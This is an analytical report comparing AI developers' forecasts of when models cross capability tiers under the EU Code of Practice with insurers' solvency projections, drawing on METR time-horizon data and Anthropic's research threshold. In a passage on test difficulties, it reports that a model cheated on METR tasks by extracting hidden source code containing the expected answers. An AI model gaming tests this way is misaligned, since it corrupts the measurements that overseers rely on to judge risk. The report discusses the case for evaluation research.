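Plans also change, which is why recital (d) has the AI Office treat information about future developments as subject to change. If the invented developer's chips arrive late and the training run planned for January starts in June, its estimate will probably turn out too early, but the recital makes it hard to treat the delay itself as a breach. The developer must still give reasons for its estimate. The recital is about plans that change after a developer has reported them, so it doesn't obviously protect a developer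 that already knew about the delay when it filed.

### What the Model Report adds

The Model Report includes a six-month development plan but no timeline estimate. Under Measure 7.3(4), the plan covers any use of other AI models, so a signatory that expects its current model to do much of the research for the next one would have to disclose that in the plan. The signatory also describes any new safeguards it intends to introduce for later models.

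These plans should be consistent with the timeline estimate. The hypothetical developer sees a 10% chance of reaching the next tier within six months, so it could reasonably describe only modest upgrades in its Model Report. If its median estimate were four months, it would need to explain why the upgrades were so modest.

Measure 7.2(2) concerns the conditions that would undermine a signatory's case for considering a model's risks acceptable. For example, a case that depends on filters blocking questions about dangerous pathogens would fail if someone published a reliable way round them, even though the model would still be in the same tier. The signatory doesn't have to say when such conditions might arise or how likely they are.

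Other parts of the Model Report may contain evidence relevant to the estimate. Under Measure 7.5, the signatory must report information that helps the AI Office understand material changes in the risk landscape. One of the Code's examples is the discovery of scaling laws that point to new ways of improving models. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to inputs such as data and computing power, and discovering a new one could bring forward the date a model reaches the next risk tier by more than any change to the six-month plan.

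### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's public framework includes no timeline estimate for any risk. It also doesn't state which tiers OpenAI's models have reached, so a reader can't tell which tier they would reach next.

OpenAI may still have made the estimates. It describes the document as the publicly available summary of its Framework under the Code, and it uses the same document to comply with California's law. Under Measure 10.2, signatories may remove sensitive commercial information from the versions they publish. They have an obvious reason to remove a timeline estimate, because a rival could use it to guess when the next large model will be ready. Only the AI Office can check whether the filed version includes the estimates.

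Developers' published commitments are often too vague to compare with what happens later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers' frameworks and found that vague wording makes it difficult to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it kept its promises. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would score 54%, three times the median. The scores cover risk management in general, so they don't show how good developers' timeline estimates are.

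### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic has publicly discussed one of its own thresholds in some detail, in documents separate from the Code. The threshold is in its Responsible Scaling Policy and concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Its history in 2026 shows how hard it can be to say when a company has crossed a threshold, let alone when it will.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), describes two ways Anthropic can meet the threshold. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years at the baseline rate. For the doubling to count, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

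Doubling the pace of progress is harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace is proportional to the square root of research effort times computing power. If AI doubles the effective research effort and computing power stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of about 1.4 (√2). Doubling the pace would take four times the research effort. METR's sample tier requires a model to more than double the speed of researchers' work, while Anthropic's threshold requires doubling the pace of progress. A model would therefore reach METR's tier first, although both sound like "AI doubles AI research".

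Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR, a nonprofit that had seen some unpublished material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) then published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version of the report.

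The second Risk Report came out in August and covered February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before. It also notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

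METR reviewed this part of the report in November and thought that the public version understated the acceleration. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted version. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough for the gap between 1.97 and 2 to mean much. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. A factor of 2 would not have been enough to show that it had, because the threshold also requires automation to account for a substantial part of the doubling, and Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its speed-up in 2025.

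Anthropic also reworded its thresholds. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new definition for AI research harder to follow but acceptable. He was more concerned about the definition for new biological weapons, which now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. A forecast made under an old definition may refer to a different event from the one a company later reports.

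Anthropic made the next statements in its share prospectus, which it filed publicly on 26 October 2026 and amended on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. In the October version, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the November amendment, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic had not yet designated any current model as over the threshold.

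Eight days later, in a second amendment, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this decision, in words that Zinner quotes, "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also removed the sentence about its current models. The day before this amendment, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the system card covers a single model, while the amendment concerns where the company thinks its research is heading.

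"May imminently meet" is weak evidence that Anthropic can predict its own progress, even though it looks like a good forecast in hindsight. The phrase has no date or probability, so almost any outcome would have been compatible with it. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has met the threshold, and it can decide that it has by changing what it expects. The forecast appeared in a prospectus, where companies have legal reasons to warn investors about a risk too early rather than too late. A claim of accelerating research may also make the shares more attractive.

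It still makes sense to take expectations into account, because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind the new models is finished. A company that waits for the benchmark may introduce its safeguards too late. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". At this threshold, Anthropic plans to record critical AI-development activity and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems.

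The Code's timeline estimate works differently, because a tier is crossed only when an existing model exceeds it. Even if Anthropic used its research threshold as a tier in its Framework, an expected doubling would be a reason to bring the estimated date forward, not a crossing. The company-wide pace of research would also be an awkward basis for a tier, since the Code requires signatories to define tiers in terms of model capabilities.

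The prospectus can't replace the estimate either, because Anthropic does not state which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from passing on forecasts for future models, among other things. Anthropic says the redactions protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Anthropic couldn't withhold a timeline estimate from the AI Office on those grounds, because signatories must provide the Framework unredacted.

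## How can the date of a tier crossing be estimated?

A developer can estimate when its models will enter the next tier by extending a trend in test results, by predicting performance from the computing power it plans to use, or by asking experts. It should probably combine these methods, since they tend to go wrong for different reasons. Whichever methods it uses, someone has to use judgment to decide what test result would put a model in the tier.

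### Extending a trend

To extend a trend, the developer fits a curve to the test results of past models by date, then finds the date at which the curve reaches the result expected from a model in the next tier. The weakest step is assuming that the curve will keep its shape.

Ordinary test scores are poorly suited to estimating a crossing date because they can't go above 100%, so they level off as models improve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures task difficulty in human working time, which has no maximum in principle. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the hours a skilled person would need, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do, so a 20-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 20 hours.

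To calculate the horizon, METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates the time where it has no reliable measurement. It then has the model attempt each task several times and fits the curve

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. That is an average over tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks of about that length and always failed at another third.

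Kwa and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the longest time horizons doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the trend with a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and got doubling times of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of the speed-up comes from the new tasks, since the old set gave 165 days for models since 2023.

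### A worked crossing date

Suppose a developer believes that its next cyber tier corresponds to tasks that take an expert 160 hours, about a month's work, and that its best model has a horizon of 20 hours. Everything in this example is invented except the doubling times. The horizon has to go from 20 hours to 40, 80 and then 160, which is three doublings. In general,

days to crossing = doubling time × log₂(task length that marks the tier ÷ current horizon)

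With the 89-day doubling time, the crossing is 267 days away. With the 207-day doubling time, it is 621 days away. The developer may also be unsure about the 160 hours, and think the right figure could be half or twice that:

| Task length that marks the tier | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 2 | 178 days | 414 days |
| 160 hours | 3 | 267 days | 621 days |
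| 320 hours | 4 | 356 days | 828 days |

If the 20-hour measurement dates from 1 January 2027, the estimated crossing dates range from late June 2027 to early April 2029. A tier that required 80% reliability instead of 50% would be crossed later. With a β of 0.6, a model's 80% horizon is a tenth of its 50% horizon, which adds more than three doublings to every row.

The range of 178 to 828 days doesn't show how likely each date is. To estimate that, the developer has to decide what probability to give each trend and task length. Suppose it gives the faster trend a 70% chance and the slower one 30%, and gives the three task lengths 25%, 50% and 25%, independently of the trend. The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are then 178, 267 and 621 days. With the same measurements, lowering the faster trend's probability to 40% raises the median from 267 to 414 days.

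Recent evidence supports the faster trend, at least at one company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A straight line fitted only to the earlier scores would have predicted that each later level would take almost twice as long to reach as it did. The index doesn't measure time horizons, so the 1.9 doesn't apply directly to the table.

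Outsiders may notice such a break late, and they lack some of the data they would need to check a developer's estimate of its own timeline. METR's calculation included unreleased models, and thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump and the pace otherwise didn't change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

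The doubling time may also change during the forecast. If the first doubling takes 89 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, three doublings take 241 days. If each takes 10% more, they take 295. Over ten doublings, the totals are 580 and 1,418 days. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) gives an example from the AI Futures timelines model, in which changing one such parameter moves the predicted arrival of the first fully automated AI coder from 2028 to 2050. Extrapolation is therefore much more reliable for a tier two doublings away than for one ten doublings away.

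### METR's 16-hour ceiling

The example's 20-hour starting point is above the range that METR considered reliable. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using.

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. None is longer than 30 hours. The fitted curve for the best models therefore depends heavily on their results on much shorter tasks.

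A model's measured horizon can fall when its record improves. In a March analysis, METR (2026) changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, and the model's horizon fell from about 12 hours to nine. This happened because a few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and pushed its midpoint up. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the horizon to just over seven hours.

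The choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. In the worked example, that is one doubling, which moves the estimated crossing date 89 days earlier or later on the faster trend and 207 days on the slower one. The 89-day doubling time is probably a little too short, because it predates a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

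The trend seems more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would move the estimated crossing date by about 107 days on the faster trend. This error would cancel out if the developer used the same tasks and times to set its tier, but not if it took the 160 hours from another source.

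A newer difficulty is that models can cheat on the tests. METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting that as a success would overstate the model's skill at the task, but the ability to extract hidden code is itself a concern when the tier is about cyber-attacks.

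METR has since changed the tasks in an update published on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting. The 16-hour warning applies to Time Horizon 1.1, so longer tasks should help to measure a 20-hour model.

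However, a developer shouldn't simply combine a horizon from the new tasks with a doubling time from the old ones. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR had measured with both of its earlier task sets. A doubling on the first scale corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the second. The sample is small and the true figure could be close to two, but a mismatch like that would distort the forecast even if the pace of progress stayed the same.

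### From a test result to a tier

The example so far rests on the assumption that a model is in the tier if it can do 160-hour tasks. A real cyber tier is more likely to describe an ability such as breaking into well-defended critical systems without human help.

The developer could ask security experts how long such an attack would take a skilled person and compare that with the length of the METR tasks a model can handle. But those tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while in a real attack a defender may notice the intruder on the third day and shut everything down. A model that handles 160-hour tasks could therefore still fail. A less capable model could also do great damage by repeating a two-hour attack against thousands of poorly protected companies. The developer can't test this directly, because it would have to let the model attack real hospitals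 and power grids.

In its sample framework, METR sets a cyber tier at a 50% success rate on challenges that take a median expert eight hours. The hypothetical model would already be past that tier if it also had a 20-hour horizon on cyber challenges. METR also warns in the framework that benchmark scores don't map clearly to real-world harm. Thresholds of eight hours and 160 hours are both defensible, and on the faster trend their crossing dates are more than a year apart.

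Even on ordinary research work, test results and real performance can differ a lot. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update on the company's use of AI, estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. These rates suggest a 50% horizon of only a few hours on OpenAI's own work, at a time when the best models' horizons were too long for METR's tests to measure well.

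In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do, and that the gap is growing. He is right that they overstate it, but OpenAI's figures give less support to his claim that growth is slow, because success at the four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% between March and October. Naam bases that claim on tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, which is a much stricter standard.

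If the invented tier refers to real work, and the model's horizon on that work is 2.5 hours instead of 20, the crossing is six doublings away instead of three. At 89 days per doubling, that is 534 days instead of 267. This estimate assumes that performance on real work improves as fast as performance on tests.

The gap also depends on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. In the November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. But Newsroom America adds that newer models are now rated "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A tier that requires judgement, such as planning a new kind of attack, could therefore be much further away than a trend in coding tasks suggests.

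More evidence doesn't always produce agreement. After reading METR's report and Anthropic's policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra (quoted by thezvi) thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its research threshold. Most of the researchers involved had leaned the other way about mid-July.

### Predicting from computing power

A developer usually knows the size of its next training run long before it knows what the model will be able to do. It can use the planned computing power and results from earlier models to predict the new model's score, then use its training schedule to estimate when a model will reach that score.

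Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, forecast benchmark scores in two steps. They first predicted a model's general ability from its release date or the computing power used to train it, then used that prediction to estimate its score on a particular benchmark. They measured general ability with either a summary of several benchmark scores or an Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. The first step explained more than 91% of the variation in general ability among frontier models, whichever input and measure they used. But computing power and ability have both risen over the years, so a close fit to past data doesn't show that the relationship will continue.

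In another invented example, each tenfold increase in computing power adds 10 points to a general score, and the developer places its next tier 12 points above its current model's score. It plans two training runs, each using four times as much computing power as the one before. Quadrupling the computing power adds 10 × log₁₀(4), or about six points, so the first model, due in June 2027, will fall short, and the second, due in February 2028, will just reach the tier.

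If better training methods make the same computing power four times as effective, the first run alone will add 12 points, and the crossing will come eight months earlier. If they make it only three times as effective, the first run will add just under 11 points, and the date won't change. A trend line doesn't show this difference, because it rises smoothly while real models arrive one at a time.

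The weakest step is again inferring a dangerous ability from a general score. The method can also miss improvements that don't come from larger training runs. Pimpale and colleagues leave out the extra computing power that newer models use while they work on an answer, an approach that began with OpenAI's o1. A forecast based on training alone would also have missed the recent acceleration at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computing power and attributed most of it to AI's help with the research.

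Outsiders can hardly use this method for the newest models. Costa found only seven models with both a METR time horizon and an estimate of the computing power used in training. The computing power estimate was missing for 19 of the 27 closed models he examined, including all those from 2026.

Forecasters can do better at predicting computing power itself. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates how many models will exceed various amounts of training computing power up to 2028. When tested on past years, its method gave a 90% range of 36 to 128 models above 10²³ calculations for 2023, and the actual number was 54. For 2021 the range was 8 to 27, and the actual number, nine, was just inside it. Ranges that wide could still help a regulator plan for the number of large models it will have to supervise, but they don't show what any of those models will be able to do.

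### Pooling judgement

A pooled forecast requires a precise question, a group of people to answer it, and a rule for combining their answers into one probability or range of dates. Suppose five experts give the chance that a developer will cross its next tier within a year as 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. The mean is 25% and the median is 20%. The median gives less weight to the 60%, which is useful if that expert was careless but a drawback if she is the only one who has seen the developer's latest model.

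Pooling works best when people make different mistakes, and forecasters of AI often start from the same evidence, including METR's chart. If n forecasters have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the typical error of their average is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

times that of a single forecaster. With a correlation of 0.6, ten forecasters reduce the error by 20%, and a thousand reduce it by less than 23%. It is more useful to find a few people with different information, such as a security tester who breaks into networks for a living and an engineer who knows the training schedule.

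Combining the estimates of several developers is harder because each defines its own tiers. The developers need to answer a common question, and the answer depends heavily on whether it asks about one particular developer or any of them. If five developers each have an independent 20% chance of crossing a common threshold within a year, the chance that at least one of them does is 67%.

### The Signatory Taskforce's joint exercise

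On 27 March 2026, the Code's Signatory Taskforce, in which signatories meet the AI Office, discussed a way to produce the joint forecasts that the Code allows. Signatories would answer the same forecasting questions, possibly twice a year, and pool their answers anonymously.

It is unclear how far the idea has progressed. At the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office discussed how evidence from the real-world use of models could support risk assessments. It also said that signatories should change their safety approach in response to competitors' riskier models only in exceptional circumstances. CADE's short account of the meeting, *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, doesn't mention the forecasting exercise, although it says the meeting ended with an update on ongoing initiatives.

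Anonymity would make it easier for developers to answer honestly, but an anonymous average would weight all answers equally, even though a developer whose unreleased model is far ahead of the rest may have by far the best information.

A pooled answer also couldn't replace a signatory's own timeline estimate. The signatory would still have to adjust a forecast of when some developer will have a model that can do 160-hour cyber tasks, to account for how far ahead or behind the signatory is and where its own tier lies. Two rounds a year may also be too few, because horizons will quadruple between rounds if they keep doubling every 89 days.

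## What kind of claim is each, and what does an error cost?

A developer that gives a 10% chance of reaching the next tier within six months is making a forecast. Most of an ORSA is a calculation of what would happen if certain assumptions held. The invented home and motor insurer's ratio of 133% for year three follows from its assumptions, and the actual ratio could be 115% even if the arithmetic is correct. A supervisor that treats the two alike may blame an insurer for the effects of a market crash, or excuse a developer whose forecast dates are always too late.

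### Plans, projections, stress results and forecasts

A plan is what the firm intends to do. A conditional projection is what follows if the stated assumptions hold, and a stress result is what follows from a specified shock. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability. ORSAs and timeline estimates mix them:

| Statement | In an ORSA | In a timeline estimate | What would refute it |
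|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sales targets, dividends, management actions | The schedule of training runs | Evidence that the firm never intended it |
| Conditional projection | Own funds and the SCR at each year-end | The crossing date if horizons keep doubling every 89 days | A calculation error, or a different result although the assumptions held |
| Stress result | The ratio after a storm and a market fall | None required, but a developer could show the date if research suddenly sped up | A calculation error, or a different result from a real shock of the same kind |
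| Forecast | Expected claims and investment returns | The chance of crossing by a given date | What happens, though one outcome rarely settles it |

Some parts of an ORSA are hard to classify. The insurer's overall solvency needs depend partly on how safe the board wants to be, which is a choice and can't be true or false. The comparison between the insurer's risk profile and the assumptions behind its SCR is mainly a claim about the present. The SCR itself contains a forecast that the insurer has at most a 0.5% chance of losing more than that amount within a year.

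*The Examination of Prospective Financial Information*, an auditing standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (edition of about 2010), calls figures a forecast if management expects the assumptions behind them to come true, and a projection if some of those assumptions are hypothetical. By that definition, the insurer's base plan is a forecast, because the board expects premiums to grow by 8% a year. The insurer therefore can't excuse every miss by saying that the figures were only conditional. But the forecast is incomplete, because the board can't tell from 133% alone how likely 120% is.

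A developer can blur the line in the other direction. "We expect to cross the tier in 2028" is a forecast, but adding "if we keep training at the current pace" makes it a projection. That projection isn't much use to the AI Office if the developer has already decided to slow down.

### What a miss proves

A supervisor learns nothing about a stress calculation when the stress doesn't happen. EIOPA's *Insurance Stress Test 2024 Technical Specifications* (2024) treats a scenario as severe if, for example, it goes beyond the confidence level of Solvency II, and as plausible if it doesn't contradict economic theory. An event with a 0.5% chance each year has only about a 2.5% chance of happening within five years. When EIOPA (2024) launched the exercise, it called the scenario hypothetical and said the test was not pass-or-fail.

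The calculation can still be wrong. If the insurer forgot that its reinsurance stops at €100 million, someone can find the error by reading the contract, without waiting for a storm. A real storm of about the right size would be a better test, because it would also show whether the reinsurer pays on time.

A plan can fail without having been false. The insurer may honestly intend to expand its motor business and then give up because a competitor halves its prices. But if board minutes showed that the directors had already rejected the expansion when they filed the ORSA, the stated plan would have been false.

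Whether an outcome proves a forecast wrong depends on the probability the forecast gave. If a developer states flatly that it won't cross a tier before 2028 and crosses it in 2027, the forecast was wrong. If it gives a 10% chance of crossing within six months and crosses in month four, it may just have been unlucky, though the crossing is still evidence. Suppose a rival forecaster had said 40%, and the AI Office had thought the two equally credible. The crossing was four times as likely under the rival's forecast, so the office should now give the rival an 80% chance of having been the better forecaster. Six months without a crossing would have been weaker evidence for the developer. That outcome was only 1.5 times as likely under the developer's forecast as under the rival's (90% against 60%), so the office should have raised the developer's chance of being the better forecaster from 50%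 to 60%.

The SCR has the same problem in a worse form. Ten years without a loss above the SCR hardly distinguish a sound calculation from a bad one. If the true chance of such a loss is 0.5% a year, the permitted level, an insurer has a 95% chance of getting through ten years without one. If the true chance is 2%, four times the permitted level, it still has an 82% chance.

### Units, data and horizons

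Insurers report in euros and in a ratio that EU law defines, so everyone can agree that an actual ratio of 125% is eight points below a projected 133%. Errors in AI developers' timeline estimates are measured in months, but each developer defines the capability tier whose date it is forecasting. The error also can't be measured until the tier is reached. If the median forecast was January 2028 and the tier has not been reached by June 2028, the forecast may be wrong by five months or by several years.

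Insurers also have far more past data. A motor insurer sees thousands of claims a year and can compare last year's projection with last year's accounts. A developer gets one result each time a model crosses a tier. If its models crossed a tier every two years in each of the four compulsory risks, it would have ten results after five years. Those results wouldn't be independent, since one large training run could produce several of them.

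The insurer can also choose how far ahead to look, within reason, and can stop at year three. According to the IAASB standard for auditors, assumptions get more speculative as the period gets longer, and the period should not extend beyond what management has a reasonable basis for. A developer that thinks the crossing will come in year six has to look at least that far ahead, although it can widen its range.

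### When the firm can change the result

Both kinds of firm can act on their own forecasts, which makes the forecasts harder to judge. The EU's 2024 insurance stress test, which modelled a worsening of geopolitical tensions for 48 insurers, indicates how much insurers think they can do. Management Solutions' *Insurance stress test 2024* (2025), a consultancy's summary, reports that their combined solvency ratio fell by 98.5 points to 123.3%. EIOPA (2024) gives the starting ratio as 221.8% and the lower figure as the ratio before the insurers took any action in response. Eight insurers fell below the requirement. CIR Magazine's *Geopolitical risks just about manageable for EU insurers* (2024) reports that all eight got back above 100% in the test by selling assets, withholding dividends or raising capital.

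They did so on paper, and the combined result may be too optimistic if several of them were counting on selling the same assets. EIOPA's *Insurance stress test 2024* notes that the responses significantly improved the results. In the UK, the Bank of England's *Life Insurance Stress Test* (2025) allowed life insurers to count only a standard set of actions. The Bank said this was to keep the results comparable, and accepted that insurers might have other options. The test's main market scenario reduced the insurers' combined capital surplus by £8.6 billion.

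An insurer's response can also hide an error. The invented insurer planned to make a €12 million profit in year one, pay a €6 million dividend and end the year with own funds of €156 million. Suppose claims are worse than expected and the profit is only €6 million, so the board cancels the dividend. Own funds are still €156 million, as projected. A supervisor that compares only the solvency ratios would think the projection had been accurate.

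A developer's forecast can turn out wrong because the developer acted on it. Suppose a developer correctly forecasts in January that the model it is training will cross the cyber tier in March, before its safeguards are ready. The Code requires it to act before going further, so it pauses the run, and the model crosses the tier in September with the safeguards in place. The January forecast now looks six months too early, though it was probably the developer's most useful forecast. Delaying only the release would not have had this effect, because the model would still have crossed the tier in March.

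A developer can nearly always delay crossing a capability threshold by training less, but it can't always cross one sooner. It also has no control over a model it has already trained that later proves more capable than the tests showed. An insurer's control is weaker in another way, because even if it stops selling new policies tomorrow, it still has to pay claims on the old ones.

### What absorbs an insurer's error

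In year three, the invented insurer expects own funds of €168 million against an SCR of €126 million, so own funds could turn out €42 million lower before it breached the requirement. It would then still have about €126 million more than it needed to cover its expected claims and other debts, excluding any debt that counts as own funds. A bad projection can therefore cost shareholders a lot of money long before it harms policyholders.

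A breach of the Solvency Capital Requirement doesn't close the insurer down. Article 138 of Solvency II, reproduced in EIOPA's *Non-Compliance with the Solvency Capital Requirement*, requires the insurer to tell the supervisor immediately and sets deadlines for fixing the breach. If the insurer notices the breach on 1 March, it must submit a realistic recovery plan by 1 May and meet the requirement again by 1 September, by restoring its own funds or reducing its risks. The supervisor can extend the September deadline to 1 December.

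The supervisor can add up to seven more years if EIOPA declares an exceptional adverse situation that affects a significant share of the market or of the lines of business concerned. The permitted causes are a sudden market crash, a long period of low interest rates and a major catastrophe. An insurer using the extension must report its progress every three months and loses the extension if it makes no significant progress. An insurer may therefore get more time to recover from a mistake that much of the market made than from one it made alone. This makes sense because a six-month deadline after a crash could force all the affected insurers to sell at the bottom of the market.

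The duty to report starts as soon as there is a risk of a breach in the next three months. Judging that risk is a forecast with legal consequences, though Article 138 doesn't specify how large the risk has to be. EIOPA's *Supervisory statement on supervisory practices and expectations* (2021) tells supervisors that they can and should step in before the ratio falls below 100%, at the latest when they see that three-month risk.

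An insurer has less time to recover if it falls below the Minimum Capital Requirement, a lower floor that also applies to every insurer. Under the amended directive on EUR-Lex, an insurer that falls below this floor, or risks doing so within three months, has one month to submit a finance scheme. The scheme must restore its capital within three months of the problem being discovered.

From 30 January 2027 supervisors will also have more power to act early. When an insurer's solvency position deteriorates, they will be able to make it suspend dividends and bonuses. A separate directive on insurers' recovery and resolution applies from the same date (Baldauf, 2025, *Solvency II 2020 Review*) and will require some insurers to write recovery plans in advance. If circumstances differ from a plan's assumptions, the supervisor can order the insurer to update the plan and then to carry out its measures.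 An insurer may therefore be required to take a management action that it had previously only intended to take.

### What absorbs a developer's error

The Code has no equivalent of the six months in Article 138. If a model's risks are not acceptable, the signatory must stop developing, selling and using it until they are. The main way to deal with a late forecast is therefore to pause, and the developer loses time and revenue.

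The Code also requires a safety margin, separate from the timeline estimate. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory has to include the margin when it decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must take account of uncertainty in the sources of risk, the assessments and the safeguards. For the assessments, one of the Code's two examples is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer whose past tests often missed abilities that users later found should therefore need a wider margin. The Code doesn't give a formula or a minimum size for the margin, whereas the SCR is tied to a stated probability of 0.5%.

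A margin can give a developer time to prepare safeguards, but how much time depends on the speed of progress. Suppose the developer acts as though a model has reached the invented 160-hour cyber tier when it reaches 80 hours. That margin is one doubling, which takes 207 days on the slower trend and 89 on the faster one. Safeguards that take six months, or about 182 days, would be ready with 25 days to spare on the slower trend and about three months late on the faster one. The margin gives the least time when progress is faster than expected, which is also when the estimated date is most likely to be too late.

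The developer can avoid this by starting from the time its safeguards need. Its forecast gives a 10% chance of reaching the tier within six months and a 50% chance within 15. If the safeguards take six months and it starts work today, it already has up to a 10% chance of being late. If it waits nine months before starting, they will be ready in month 15, and the chance of being late is up to 50%. In general,

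chance of being late ≤ P(T ≤ delay before starting + time the safeguards take)

where T is the time until the crossing. The true chance can be lower because the developer may be able to pause training, or because some safeguards are needed only at release. It can also be higher than the first calculation suggests if the safeguards overrun. With an even chance that they take six months or 15, independent of the crossing date, starting today leaves up to a 30% chance of being late.

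The median date is therefore a poor guide to when work should start. A developer that aims to finish its safeguards by the median date will be late half the time. In the example, waiting nine months adds 40 percentage points to the chance of being late. If being late would cost €100 million, waiting is worth it only if it saves more than €40 million, assuming the developer learns nothing in the meantime that would make it start sooner. That threshold depends on whose costs the €100 million includes. The developer will count its lost sales but may not count a hospital's losses from a cyber-attack.

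Some delays are more serious than others. If filters for a public release are two months late, the developer can hold the release for two months. But if protection against theft is late, the model may already have been copied, and a pause can't undo that. The Code sensibly lets signatories phase in security measures as a model becomes more capable, but an estimate that is too late can then leave a model poorly protected when it is first worth stealing.

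Estimates can also be too cautious. A developer that expects to cross a threshold in six months but takes three years may have spent a lot on safeguards it didn't yet need, or held back a useful product. An insurer that is too pessimistic holds more capital than it needs, at its customers' or shareholders' expense. Firms can usually recover from these mistakes more easily than from the opposite ones.

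### Reasons to shade the figures

An insurer that wants to pay dividends or grow has a reason to be optimistic, and a slightly optimistic assumption can be enough to meet its capital target. If the invented insurer assumed claims equal to 71% of premiums instead of 70%, its year-three ratio would fall from 133% to 129.5%, just below the board's 130% target. Three years of claims data would rarely show which assumption was right, so a manager whose bonus depends on growth can choose 70% without lying.

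The new powers over dividends may make this slightly worse. When supervisors consider restricting vulnerable insurers' dividends during a sector-wide shock, they must take into account a forward-looking assessment in line with the one in the ORSA. An insurer that frankly reports a gloomy projection could give its supervisor a reason to stop its dividend.

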